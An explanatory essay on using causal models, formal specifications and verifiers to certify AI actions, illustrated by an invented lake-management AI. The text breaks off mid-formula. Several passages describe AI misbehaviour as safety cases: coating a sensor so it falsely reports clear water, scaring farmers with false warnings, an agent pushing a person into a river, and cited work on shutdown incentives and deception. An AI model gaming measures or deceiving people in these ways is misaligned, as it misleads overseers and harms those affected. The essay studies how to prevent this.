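# Causal models as a basis for constraining AI interventions: proving the intended effect and ruling out side effects

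## What is asked of the AI, and the causal ideas behind it

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. Researchers can use it to compute what would happen if somebody deliberately changed one of the variables. The American biologist Sewall Wright did much of the early work in the 1920s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) recounts. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists have since developed the method to study the effects of medicines, policies and other deliberate changes. Some AI safety researchers now want to use it to decide whether an AI system may take an action it proposes.

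Under the proposed rule, an AI may act on the world only after someone has used a causal model of the system it would act on to show that the action will very probably have its intended effect and will not cause certain listed or measurable kinds of harm elsewhere. The developer, the operator, an outside reviewer or the AI itself may do this, as long as other people can check the work.

The second half of the rule exists because an action can do exactly what its user wanted and still do damage. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, describes a coding agent that writes a database migration. The code is valid and matches the request, but it silently removes a constraint that other services depend on, and the trouble appears one or two steps later. A side effect is any change an action causes besides the intended effect.

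We use one invented example throughout. An AI that manages a lake proposes to treat it with aluminium salts next spring, regardless of what happens over the winter. The salts bind phosphorus, a nutrient that algae feed on. The intended effect is to prevent an algal bloom that summer, and harm to the fish would be a side effect.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework behind the rule. In this framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system the AI acts on, used to predict the effects of the AI's action. The specification states exactly which outcomes the action must bring about and which it must avoid, and with what probabilities.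 The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the action meets the specification according to the world model. If it does, the verifier issues a certificate, which is a checkable record of the claim, the assumptions, the argument and the bound.

For the lake, the world model relates winter weather, treatment and blooms. The specification might require at least a 0.90 probability that the summer stays free of blooms, and set limits on harm to fish. The verifier calculates the probability from the model and passes or rejects the proposal.

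Under this definition, the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing time. The formal definition also allows the world model to return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If experts can only place the chance of a bloom within a range, a cautious verifier uses the least favourable value.

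The definition does not depend on how the AI works inside. An opaque neural network may propose the treatment, provided the verifier can approve the proposal. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues, similar to the lake but on a planetary scale, is a "climate agent" whose geoengineering schemes verifiably stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem. The example covers both the intended effect and side effects, but it is only a few lines long and nobody has built the agent. Parts of the idea are older. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed constraints on what a planning program may disturb in the 1990s. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme to develop the idea.

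Under the definition, the guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". If that model is wrong, even a flawless proof is no guide to what will happen in the lake.

An experiment in *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. An AI system explored puzzle games without knowing the rules, wrote down the rules it inferred, and proved theorems about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On two levels of one game, the researchers set the move limit just below the minimum needed to win and looked for a proof that winning was impossible. All six runs produced a proof that passed the checker, but two of the proofs gave the wrong minimum. On one level the proof gave 20 moves where the game allows a win in 19, because the AI had not discovered that a block collects fuel by growing onto it. On the other it gave 47 where the game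 allows 36, because the AI had blamed a failed shot on limited range when the terrain was the cause. Both proofs were valid for the rules the AI had learned, but those rules left out moves that the game permits. With a limit of 19 moves, the first proof would have certified a possible win as impossible.

A proof that treatment cannot harm the fish has the same form. It rules out every route in the model from the treatment to the harm, but does not cover routes the model omits.

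The same experiments give a practical reason for certificates to list their assumptions. Pan and colleagues planted one false rule in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find a case where the altered model did not match the game. On one level of the game, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. When it also received the list of rules the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29 of 42, almost as many as when the researchers told it which rule was false (30 of 42).

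Model error is the gap between what the world model predicts and what the real system does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting confidence in a safety proof to account for it. If there is reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n, rather than 1. If ε is 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.90 for a ten-step plan.

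One objection is that lakes, let alone societies, are too complicated for any model to be good enough. One reply in the paper is that the AI systems most to be feared are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate models must be possible where such plans succeed reliably. This reply seems weak, because the AI's predictive skill may sit in a network that nobody can audit, and a clumsy action can ruin a lake without any reliable planning. The better reply is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world. For example, a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so reviewers can challenge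 them.

### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

The model must be causal because a purely predictive model can be accurate and still be wrong about what an action would do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains causal models using the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and on the position of the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. An equation describes each dependence. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It contains less information than the equations, since an arrow shows that the flame affects the meat but not by how much. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. The equations hold only if conditions left out of the model, such as the oxygen in the air, stay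 the same.

The causal model of the lake has three variables: the winter W, which is dry or wet; the treatment A, which is 1 if the lake is treated and 0 if not; and the summer Y, which is clear or has a bloom. An arrow runs from A to Y because treatment affects blooms. Another runs from W to Y because wet winters wash phosphorus off the land. The third runs from W to A because past managers treated the lake mostly after dry winters, perhaps because the access road floods in wet ones. Their reasons don't affect the calculation.

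An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine its value. Setting A to 1 is written do(A=1). In the model, this replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows that point into A. The effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows. If someone holds the grill's flame at low by some outside means, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob put it. Likewise, treating the lake in spring does not change the winter before it.

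The winter is a confounder, a variable that affects both whether an action is taken and how things turn out. Randomised trials deal with confounders by physically cutting the arrows from them to the action. When a coin decides which patients receive a drug, their education, their insurance and the doctor's hunches no longer affect that decision. Without a trial, analysts often assume that decisions were as good as random once they account for the recorded facts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this assumption holds by design in a randomised trial and usually only approximately elsewhere. A judge or a care worker, for example, reacts to a person's demeanour, which is seldom recorded.

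### The lake in the records and the lake under treatment

Half of all winters are dry. Past managers treated after 80% of the dry winters and after 20% of the wet ones. The table shows these frequencies as counts for 1,000 recorded summers on lakes of this kind, and the last column gives the chance of a bloom-free summer in each case.

| Winter | Treatment | Summers | Bloom-free | Chance of a bloom-free summer |
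|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Treated | 400 | 380 | 0.95 |
| Dry | Untreated | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Wet | Treated | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Wet | Untreated | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |

Start with the treated summers as they stand in the records. There are 400 + 100 = 500 of them, and 380 + 70 = 450 stayed clear, which is 90%. In probabilities:

P(clear | A=1) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of dry and wet winters among the treated years. They reflect the habits of the managers.

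Now suppose that the AI treats every year. The managers' habits drop out, and the winters arrive in their natural proportions. Of 1,000 summers, 500 follow a dry winter, of which 475 stay clear, and 500 follow a wet one, of which 350 stay clear. That makes 825:

P(clear | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825

For a policy of never treating, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55.

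Both calculations for treatment use the same chances from the table but weight them differently. If the specification requires a chance of at least 0.90, the action fails, even though the rate in the records is high enough. In 1,000 summers, the specification allows 100 blooms, and the action would leave 175. The records also overstate the benefit of treatment over doing nothing. Untreated summers stayed clear only 40% of the time (200 of 500), so treatment seems to add 50 percentage points when it actually adds 27.5.

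The 0.90 is correct as a prediction. Someone who knows only that one of the old managers treated a lake last spring should put the chance of a clear summer at 0.90, because the treatment is also evidence of a dry winter. When the AI treats regardless of the winter, its decision is not evidence of a dry winter. More records of the same kind would not help, since they would only make the 0.90 more precise.

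Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect as well as inflate it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug when they see it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, so the drug appears to help. But 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% if nobody did.

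Even a cleverer analysis could not get the right answer from the records alone. Suppose nobody had written down the winters at the lake. The records would then show only that managers treated the lake in half of the years, and that 90% of treated summers and 40% of untreated ones stayed clear. Two different causal models reproduce these figures exactly. In one, the managers decide by tossing a coin and the winter plays no part, and treating every year gives a 0.90 chance of a clear summer. In the other, which includes the winters, that chance is 0.825. No analysis of the figures can show which model is right. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. Some knowledge of the causes has to come from outside the data. At the lake, this is the causal graph, which justifies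 reweighting the chances by winter. Given that graph and the records of the winters, the effect of treatment is identifiable, meaning that one can compute it from the available data.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some questions are about a single case rather than an action's average effect. Suppose the AI treats the lake after a wet winter and a bloom comes anyway. We might ask whether the lake would have stayed clear that summer without the treatment. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in the same case had the action been different. Counterfactuals matter to the rule because "the treatment did harm" can naturally mean that things would have gone better without it.

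The lake table is not enough to determine whether treatment causes blooms in summers that would otherwise have been clear. After wet winters, 70% of treated summers stay clear, compared with 30% of untreated ones. Treatment could be preventing blooms in 40 of every 100 such summers and causing none. It could also be preventing 70 and causing 30, which would mean that it reverses the outcome of every summer. Both possibilities fit the table, as does anything in between. When dry winters are included, the share of summers in which treatment causes a bloom could be anywhere from 0 to 17.5%.

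*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that push and grasp objects, shows that this holds in general. Recorded outcomes can determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not the effect in an individual case or the probability that the switch does harm. Randomised trials have the same limit, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same lake in the same year. A causal model with a full equation for every variable does give these quantities. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. But those figures depend on the exact form of the equations, which somebody would have to defend in a real case.

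### When a prediction is enough

The probability predicted from records sometimes equals the probability under intervention, and then a non-causal model gives the right answer. Suppose the AI waits until spring, when it knows what the winter was like. After a dry winter, treated lakes in the records have a 0.95 chance of a clear summer. Deciding to treat a lake gives it the same chance, because the AI already knows the winter and the treatment adds no information about it. The proposal now meets the required 0.90. After a wet winter, both probabilities are 0.70 and the proposal fails.

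Yang and colleagues state the conditions for this agreement. The main one is that nothing outside the recorded history affects both the action and the outcome. The record need not contain every cause of the outcome. For example, unmeasured phosphorus in the sediment may affect blooms, which makes predictions less certain but does not bias them as long as the managers did not know about it. If they sampled the sediment, treated accordingly and threw the results away, the phosphorus is a hidden confounder and the agreement no longer holds. Another condition is that the records contain cases of the action in the circumstances at hand. If the managers had never treated after a wet winter, the table would have no 0.70 in it, and a predictive model's estimate of that number would be a guess.

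Madapathi gives the same main condition and adds that a causal structure can still be useful where that condition holds, because it lets a planner combine mechanisms learned separately. Madapathi compared a causally structured model with three unstructured ones in simulated systems of ten variables, where training actions were chosen at random to avoid confounding. Models were scored on their rate of safety violations, scaled so that a planner with a perfect model of the system would score 0 and one that ignored the effects of its actions would score 1. On single actions of the kind seen in training, the structured model scored 0.25 and the best unstructured model 0.31, a difference within the noise. On pairs of actions that never occurred together in training, the scores were 0.18 and 0.28, respectively. The systems were small and synthetic, and a version of the structured model that had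 to learn its own variables did worse than the unstructured models.

Whether some unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome is a causal question that cannot be settled from the data used to train the predictor. If the AI chose all the past actions itself and logged everything it saw when choosing, there is no such factor. When the log comes from human managers, somebody has to find out what they knew but did not write down.

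## Stating the intended effect

The goal "prevent an algal bloom next summer" leaves open how green the water may get, when summer ends and how sure the AI has to be. Before anyone can prove that the treatment will work, someone has to replace this goal with a statement that a calculation could show to be true or false.

### The parts of a claim

Drug trials face the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) advises researchers to define an "estimand", a precise description of the treatment effect they want to measure, before a trial starts. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists its five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the "intercurrent events", which are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or whether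 it exists. For example, two patients may take the same drug and have the same result, but if one also took a second medicine, we learn different things about the drug from their results.

A claim about the lake needs much the same parts. The outcome variable is the open-water concentration of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and the threshold is the concentration at which a bloom begins. The dates are 1 June to 30 September, and the population is lakes like those in the records. The condition is that the AI treats the lake in spring, whatever the winter was like. The last two parts are the required probability and the comparison, if there is one.

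Intercurrent events are easy to forget. Suppose a manager sees the algae thickening in July and adds a second dose, and the lake stays clear. One option is to count that summer as a success, which measures the whole policy of treating in spring and stepping in where necessary. But managers are likelier to step in when the spring treatment is failing, so this option credits the treatment with its own rescues. Our claim counts such a summer as a failure, and the counts in the records have to follow the same convention. In words, the claim is:

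*For lakes like those in the records, if the AI applies aluminium salts in spring, whatever the winter was like, then with probability at least 0.90 chlorophyll stays below the bloom threshold from June to September without a second treatment.*

### The claim in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities, and Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one language for specifications. In PCTL, F means "at some point", G means "at every point" and U means "until". P with a bound gives the required probability of the statement in brackets after it. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) gives the example P≥0.9 [Φ U≤10 Ψ], which means that, with probability at least 0.9, Ψ becomes true within ten steps and Φ stays true until then.

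For the lake, let each step be a month and let October, before the winter, be month 0. June is then month 8 and September month 11, and the claim becomes:

P≥0.90 [ G[8,11] clear ]

This formula does not mention the treatment. An ordinary probability operator describes one fixed system, running whatever policy it happens to run. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, add the missing piece, an operator that first applies an intervention and then evaluates the probability. Write φ for "G[8,11] clear", I₁ for the policy of treating in spring and I₀ for the policy of not treating. The claim is now:

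I₁@0 . P≥0.90 (φ)

The "@0" means that the intervention starts from the present state. A positive number would go back that many steps along an observed history and pose a counterfactual question. A further operator, written Δ, takes the difference between two interventions, so "at least 0.25 better than no treatment" becomes:

Δ@0 (I₁, I₀) . P≥0.25 (φ)

Both formulas start from a known present state, and the logic has no direct way to average over several possible present states. The clock therefore starts in October, when the winter is still in the future, so that the probability covers both kinds of winter.

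The position of the P matters too. Take the claim that a treated lake stays clear after a wet winter with probability at least 0.80. Leaving out the dates, there are two ways to write it, where ⇒ means "if … then":

P≥0.80 [ wet ⇒ clear ]

wet ⇒ P≥0.80 [ clear ]

The first version is true. Half of all winters are dry, and in those years the "if … then" holds automatically, whatever happens in the lake. Adding the clear summers after wet winters gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85. The second version is false, because the chance of a clear summer after a wet winter is only 0.70. As the condition gets rarer, the first version becomes less reliable, and eventually it holds even for a treatment that never works.

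For this reason, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) puts the probability after the condition. The paper extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates engineers' requirements from restricted English into formulas. The extended tool could express 334 of 391 requirements from published research, public repositories and an aviation company. It would not be able to express the lake claim, because FRET cannot yet handle a time window that starts later than zero.

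The researchers' experience suggests that people should not write such formulas unaided. It took about 30 hours of discussion to confirm that the formulas for the company's 21 requirements meant what its engineers intended. Automated tests also exposed an error in the researchers' translation rules, which applied a requirement meant to hold throughout a mode of operation only if that mode eventually ended. The threshold in one requirement about detecting obstacles on a runway is "greater than 0.99%" in ordinary English but "> 0.9999" in the structured version.

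### Clear enough, or clearer than without treatment

Treating the lake every year fails one form of the claim but meets the other. It reaches only 0.825, short of the required 0.90, but its gain of 0.275 over never treating is more than the required 0.25. The table also shows which forms are met by an AI that waits until spring and knows what the winter was like.

| Winter | Treated | Untreated | Gain | At least 0.90? | At least 0.25 better? |
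|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.825 | 0.55 | 0.275 | Fails | Passes |
| Dry | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Passes | Fails |
| Wet | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Fails | Passes |

The two forms give different results in every row. An AI held to the first would treat the lake only after dry winters, when treatment is least needed. If it were held to the second, it would treat after wet winters, when the salts help most, though 30 in 100 of those summers would still have a bloom. If the specification required both forms, the AI would never treat the lake.

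The absolute form is right when someone will rely on the lake, such as a town that draws drinking water from it and needs the water to be clear regardless of the cause. But an action can pass this test without having any effect. If a lake has a 0.95 chance of staying clear by itself, adding a bucket of tap water passes the test.

The comparative form is right when the decision is whether to act at all, since the treatment costs money and puts aluminium in the water. Drug regulators use this form. The FDA describes a treatment effect as a comparison with what would have happened to the same patients under an alternative. The form also works for harms. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of the British research programme mentioned earlier, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. "Doing nothing" needs its own definition, which belongs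 with the discussion of side effects.

A certificate for an intervention should nearly always include a comparative claim, because an action with no effect should not pass. When people depend on the result, it should also include the absolute claim. Whoever sets the two thresholds should check that some action can meet both.

### Outcomes in the world, and a point at which to stop

Claims about the AI's outputs, for instance that the order for salts stays under a certain tonnage, would be easier to write but wouldn't show whether the order will work. A reviewer could check the tonnage by reading the order, without a world model, but the same order gives a 0.95 chance of a clear summer after a dry winter and 0.70 after a wet one. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world,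 often in complicated ways. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would create another problem, because someone would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Claims about outputs are enough when the output itself is the danger. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Claims about outcomes can also be easier to write than claims about outputs. For instance, nobody has a formal definition of correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but engineers can define a collision.

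The AI must also be able to satisfy the claim completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this because a system that has met its specification has no further reason to optimise. An AI told to "make the lake as clear as possible" never reaches that point, because another load of salts might always make the water clearer. It can stop once a plan meets a required probability of at least 0.90. A bounded scale is not enough if the target is out of reach. Nothing in the lake records reaches a probability of 1, so an AI required to find a plan that does would tend towards ever stronger measures.

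### From human judgement to complete formal statements

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on eight levels by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to implement it. The right-hand column applies the levels to the lake.

| Level | Kind of specification | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI treats as it sees fit |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition | Lake scientists look over the plan and vote |
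| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A language model applies the rule "keep the lake healthy" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | The bloom claim above |
| 4 | Formal logic with neural networks supplying some concepts | The same claim, with a network judging from photographs what a bloom is |
| 5 | Formal statements built from parts that AI writes and people audit | An AI drafts claims about algae, fish and drinking water, and experts check each one |
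| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | A full definition of a healthy lake |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Everything anyone values about the lake, and about everything else |

A higher level is not always a better choice. Nobody knows how to write level 7, and level 4 can be less transparent than level 3 because the network's representation of a bloom may differ from our concept of one in ways that readers can't see from the formula. Level 3, however, protects only what its authors thought to mention.

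Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specification and its assumptions, and that people will most need to audit these. This is a reason to keep claims short enough for a lake manager to read and dispute.

### Meeting the measure and missing the aim

Chlorophyll is a proxy for what people want, which is a lake they can swim in and drink from. It is usually a good proxy, but it becomes a problem when an AI chooses actions for their effect on it. This is Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern made popular.

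*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms, following Manheim and Garrabrant, and each could operate at the lake.

- **Regressional:** the proxy and the aim correlate imperfectly. The plan with the best predicted chlorophyll reading is probably also one whose prediction erred on the good side.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the system out of the range where the correlation held. At a high enough dose the water may be clear because little can live in it.
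- **Causal:** the proxy and the aim go together for some reason other than the proxy causing the aim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of chatbot answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial:** the AI manipulates the proxy itself.

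The lake example already includes a case of the causal kind, in which the 0.90 in the records falls to 0.825 when the AI treats every year.

How much damage a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the law is very weak if the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If large errors are common enough, and more common than large values of the goal itself, a higher score tends to go with a worse result among the highest-scoring options. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the problem across a wide range of environments in which AI systems learn by trial and error.

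This gives whoever writes the claim a second reason to ask for a threshold instead of a maximum, because the proxy is least reliable at the most extreme scores. It is also a reason to limit doses to the range that the records cover.

### The right result by the wrong route

Suppose the claim refers to what a sensor in the lake reports, and the salts leave a film on the sensor that makes it report clear water all summer. The causal graph has two routes from the treatment A to the report R, one through the state of the lake Y and one through the condition of the sensor S:

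A → Y → R

A → S → R

A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that travels along chosen routes. To calculate it, let the treatment change the variables on those routes and hold the others at the values they would have had without treatment. Let R be 1 if the sensor reports a clear summer and 0 if not. Write Y₁ and S₁ for the lake and the sensor with treatment, Y₀ and S₀ for the same without it, and E for the average over all the summers that might occur. Then:

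Total effect = E[R(Y₁, S₁)] − E[R(Y₀, S₀)]

Effect through the lake = E[R(Y₁, S₀)] − E[R(Y₀, S₀)]

If a clean sensor is always right and a coated one always reports clear water, the total effect on the report is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, while the effect through the lake is 0.825 − 0.55 = 0.275. A claim about the report would pass the 0.90 test because the probability of a clear report is 1, although the probability that the lake is clear is only 0.825. Coating the sensor without adding salts to the water would also pass, with an effect through the lake of zero.

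Here the simplest remedy is to make the claim about the lake and have someone other than the AI take the water samples. Path-specific effects are more useful when the AI achieves a real result by objectionable means. For example, an AI might prevent blooms by frightening farmers with false warnings until they stop using fertiliser. A claim about chlorophyll alone would still hold, because the lake really would be clear.

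*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the idea to training AI agents. In the paper, part of the world is "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with people's political beliefs. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. This removes every path in the causal graph from the action through the delicate part to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by influencing that part.

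One example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while the path-specific agent, which is scored as if the person were still in the way, takes the long way. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of this by going the short way, although it had not pushed them for that purpose.

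A second experiment shows the limits of the method. Simulated recommendation systems earned rewards for clicks, and users grew fonder of whatever topics they saw. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence something makes a system safe only if accidental influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

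These effects are also difficult to estimate, because experiments generally cannot identify them over more than a single time step. The problem arises when one variable feeds both a permitted route and a forbidden one. At the lake, the cloud of particles that the salts form could be such a variable, if it both binds phosphorus and coats the sensor. The calculation requires the cloud to be present for the lake and absent for the sensor in the same summer. No experiment can arrange that, so someone has to supply equations or a simulation and justify them.

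Later papers apply the same approach to other routes. *Human Control* (2023) treats one method of making an AI indifferent to shutdown as a special case that blocks the route from the AI's action to the human's decision to shut it down. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) trains agents with the link from one player's move to another player's decision removed. In a war game this produced an honest policy, but in a game where all the reward depended on that link, the agents had nothing left to learn from. *MONA* (2025) uses the test for routes in the graph to show that an agent trained only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step has no incentive to control later states.

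All of this concerns what an agent has reason to do, but a certificate has to cover what will happen. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of influence that includes accidental side effects. The salts may coat the sensor even if the AI gains nothing from it, so the certificate needs a separate limit on the probability of coating.

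## Stating which side effects are ruled out

The other part of the specification states what the treatment must not do. "Do no harm" is too vague for a verifier to check, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

### Constraints above and below the goal

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a user asking a program to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they added two kinds of constraint to a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids every action that would make the statement C false. The second, restore(C), lets a plan make C false along the way, as long as C is true again at the end.

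A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, so if the program can free disk space only by deleting files that have no backup, it must refuse the request. The goal takes priority over a restore constraint, so the program carries out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

At the lake, dont-disturb might protect the fish, and restore might cover the gate on the access road. The AI may open the gate to bring in the salts and should close it afterwards. The treatment still goes ahead if the gate jams, but the AI may not carry out a plan that would kill the fish, even if no other plan prevents the bloom.

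Both constraints apply only to new damage. If C is already false at the start, the agent does not have to make it true. The constraints therefore never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint. If deleting a file would break the rule about backups, the planner can copy the file to tape first. If it finds no remedy of this kind, it drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. For restore constraints, it first makes a plan that reaches the goal and then adds steps to clean up. These steps can make a new mess, as when crumbs from a countertop fall on a clean floor, so the planner checks them too. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise includes whether a repair causes new harm among its criteria for comparing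 agents that repair damage.

The planner works in a world where nothing changes unless the agent changes it and every action has only one possible result. At a real lake, fish sometimes die without any treatment, and no treatment is certain to spare them. An absolute ban on risk to the fish would rule out every plan, so the constraint has to limit the probability that fish die.

### The ramification problem

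Weld and Etzioni also require the description of each action to list everything that the action changes. If a robot moves block A from block B to block C, the description must state both that A is no longer on B and that the top of B is now clear, even though the second fact follows from the first.

This requirement avoids the ramification problem, the problem of working out an action's indirect effects from its direct ones. A person can write out all the effects by hand when there are only three blocks. For the lake, the entry for "apply aluminium salts" would have to include the drop in phosphorus, any change in the water's acidity, the dissolved aluminium that results, its effect on gills, the effect on the insects that the fish eat, and so on. Many of these effects also depend on the state of the lake at the time. If the entry leaves out the effect on gills, the planner finds no conflict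 with the constraint that protects the fish and approves the plan.

A causal model makes it easier to state which side effects are ruled out, because the modeller can calculate an intervention's consequences from its equations. The modeller describes the effect of acidity on gills once, and that description applies to every action that changes the acidity. But the modeller still has to include the arrow from acidity to gills, and a harm that depends on a variable missing from the model can't show up in any calculation. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues suggest in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) that this is one reason planning researchers long overlooked side effects. People usually write planning models by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent anything else.

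### A list of protected variables

The simplest way to carry dont-disturb over to an uncertain world is a list of harms, each with a limit on its probability. The result is easy to read, and a verifier can check each limit separately. The limits do add up, however. Suppose the list names twenty harms other than fish kills, such as too much aluminium in the drinking water or the loss of a mussel bed, and allows each a probability of 0.005. Write H₁ to H₂₀ for the twenty harms. Then:

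P(H₁ or H₂ or … or H₂₀) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(H₂₀) ≤ 20 × 0.005 = 0.10

The sum of the twenty probabilities can't be lower than the probability of at least one harm, because it counts each summer once for every harm that occurs in it. This holds however the harms are related. The probability of at least one harm would be at most 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 0.095, if the harms were independent, and at most 0.005 if they only ever occurred together. Unless someone can justify a stronger assumption about how the harms are related, an owner who accepts twenty limits of 0.005 is accepting a risk of up to 0.1. To keep the total to 0.01, each limit would have to be 0.0005, and showing that a harm is that rare takes a lot of data.

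The bound covers only the harms on the list. Suppose the treatment also has a 0.30 chance of wiping out a rare snail that nobody thought of. All twenty limits still hold, and the bound of 0.10 is still correct for the listed harms, but the chance of some serious harm is at least 0.30. Tightening the twenty limits would not reduce the risk to the snail.

An AI might notice such harms by itself. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will use fuel to avoid killing animals when the task doesn't mention this harm. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied unrequested changes by such agents mostly in evaluation and less in training. A good score on such a test would be encouraging, but it would not give a verifier a limit to check.

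### A general penalty on change

Some researchers have tried to do without the list and penalise an AI for changing the world at all. The penalty depends on a baseline, which is the course of events with which we compare the result of an action. If s is the state the AI has brought about, s′ is the baseline state and d measures how far apart they are, the AI maximises:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

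The weight β lets the AI make changes that the task needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could break a vase by taking a shortcut with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by the shortcut but not the reward for the omelette.

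An obvious choice for d is whether the AI can still get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the AI does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the AI can no longer reach. Let reach(s, x) be 1 if the AI can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't, and let N be the number of states. Then:

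d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. All four are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.50. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation looks at how well the AI could still pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a set of auxiliary goals that it is not meant to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The AI maximises:

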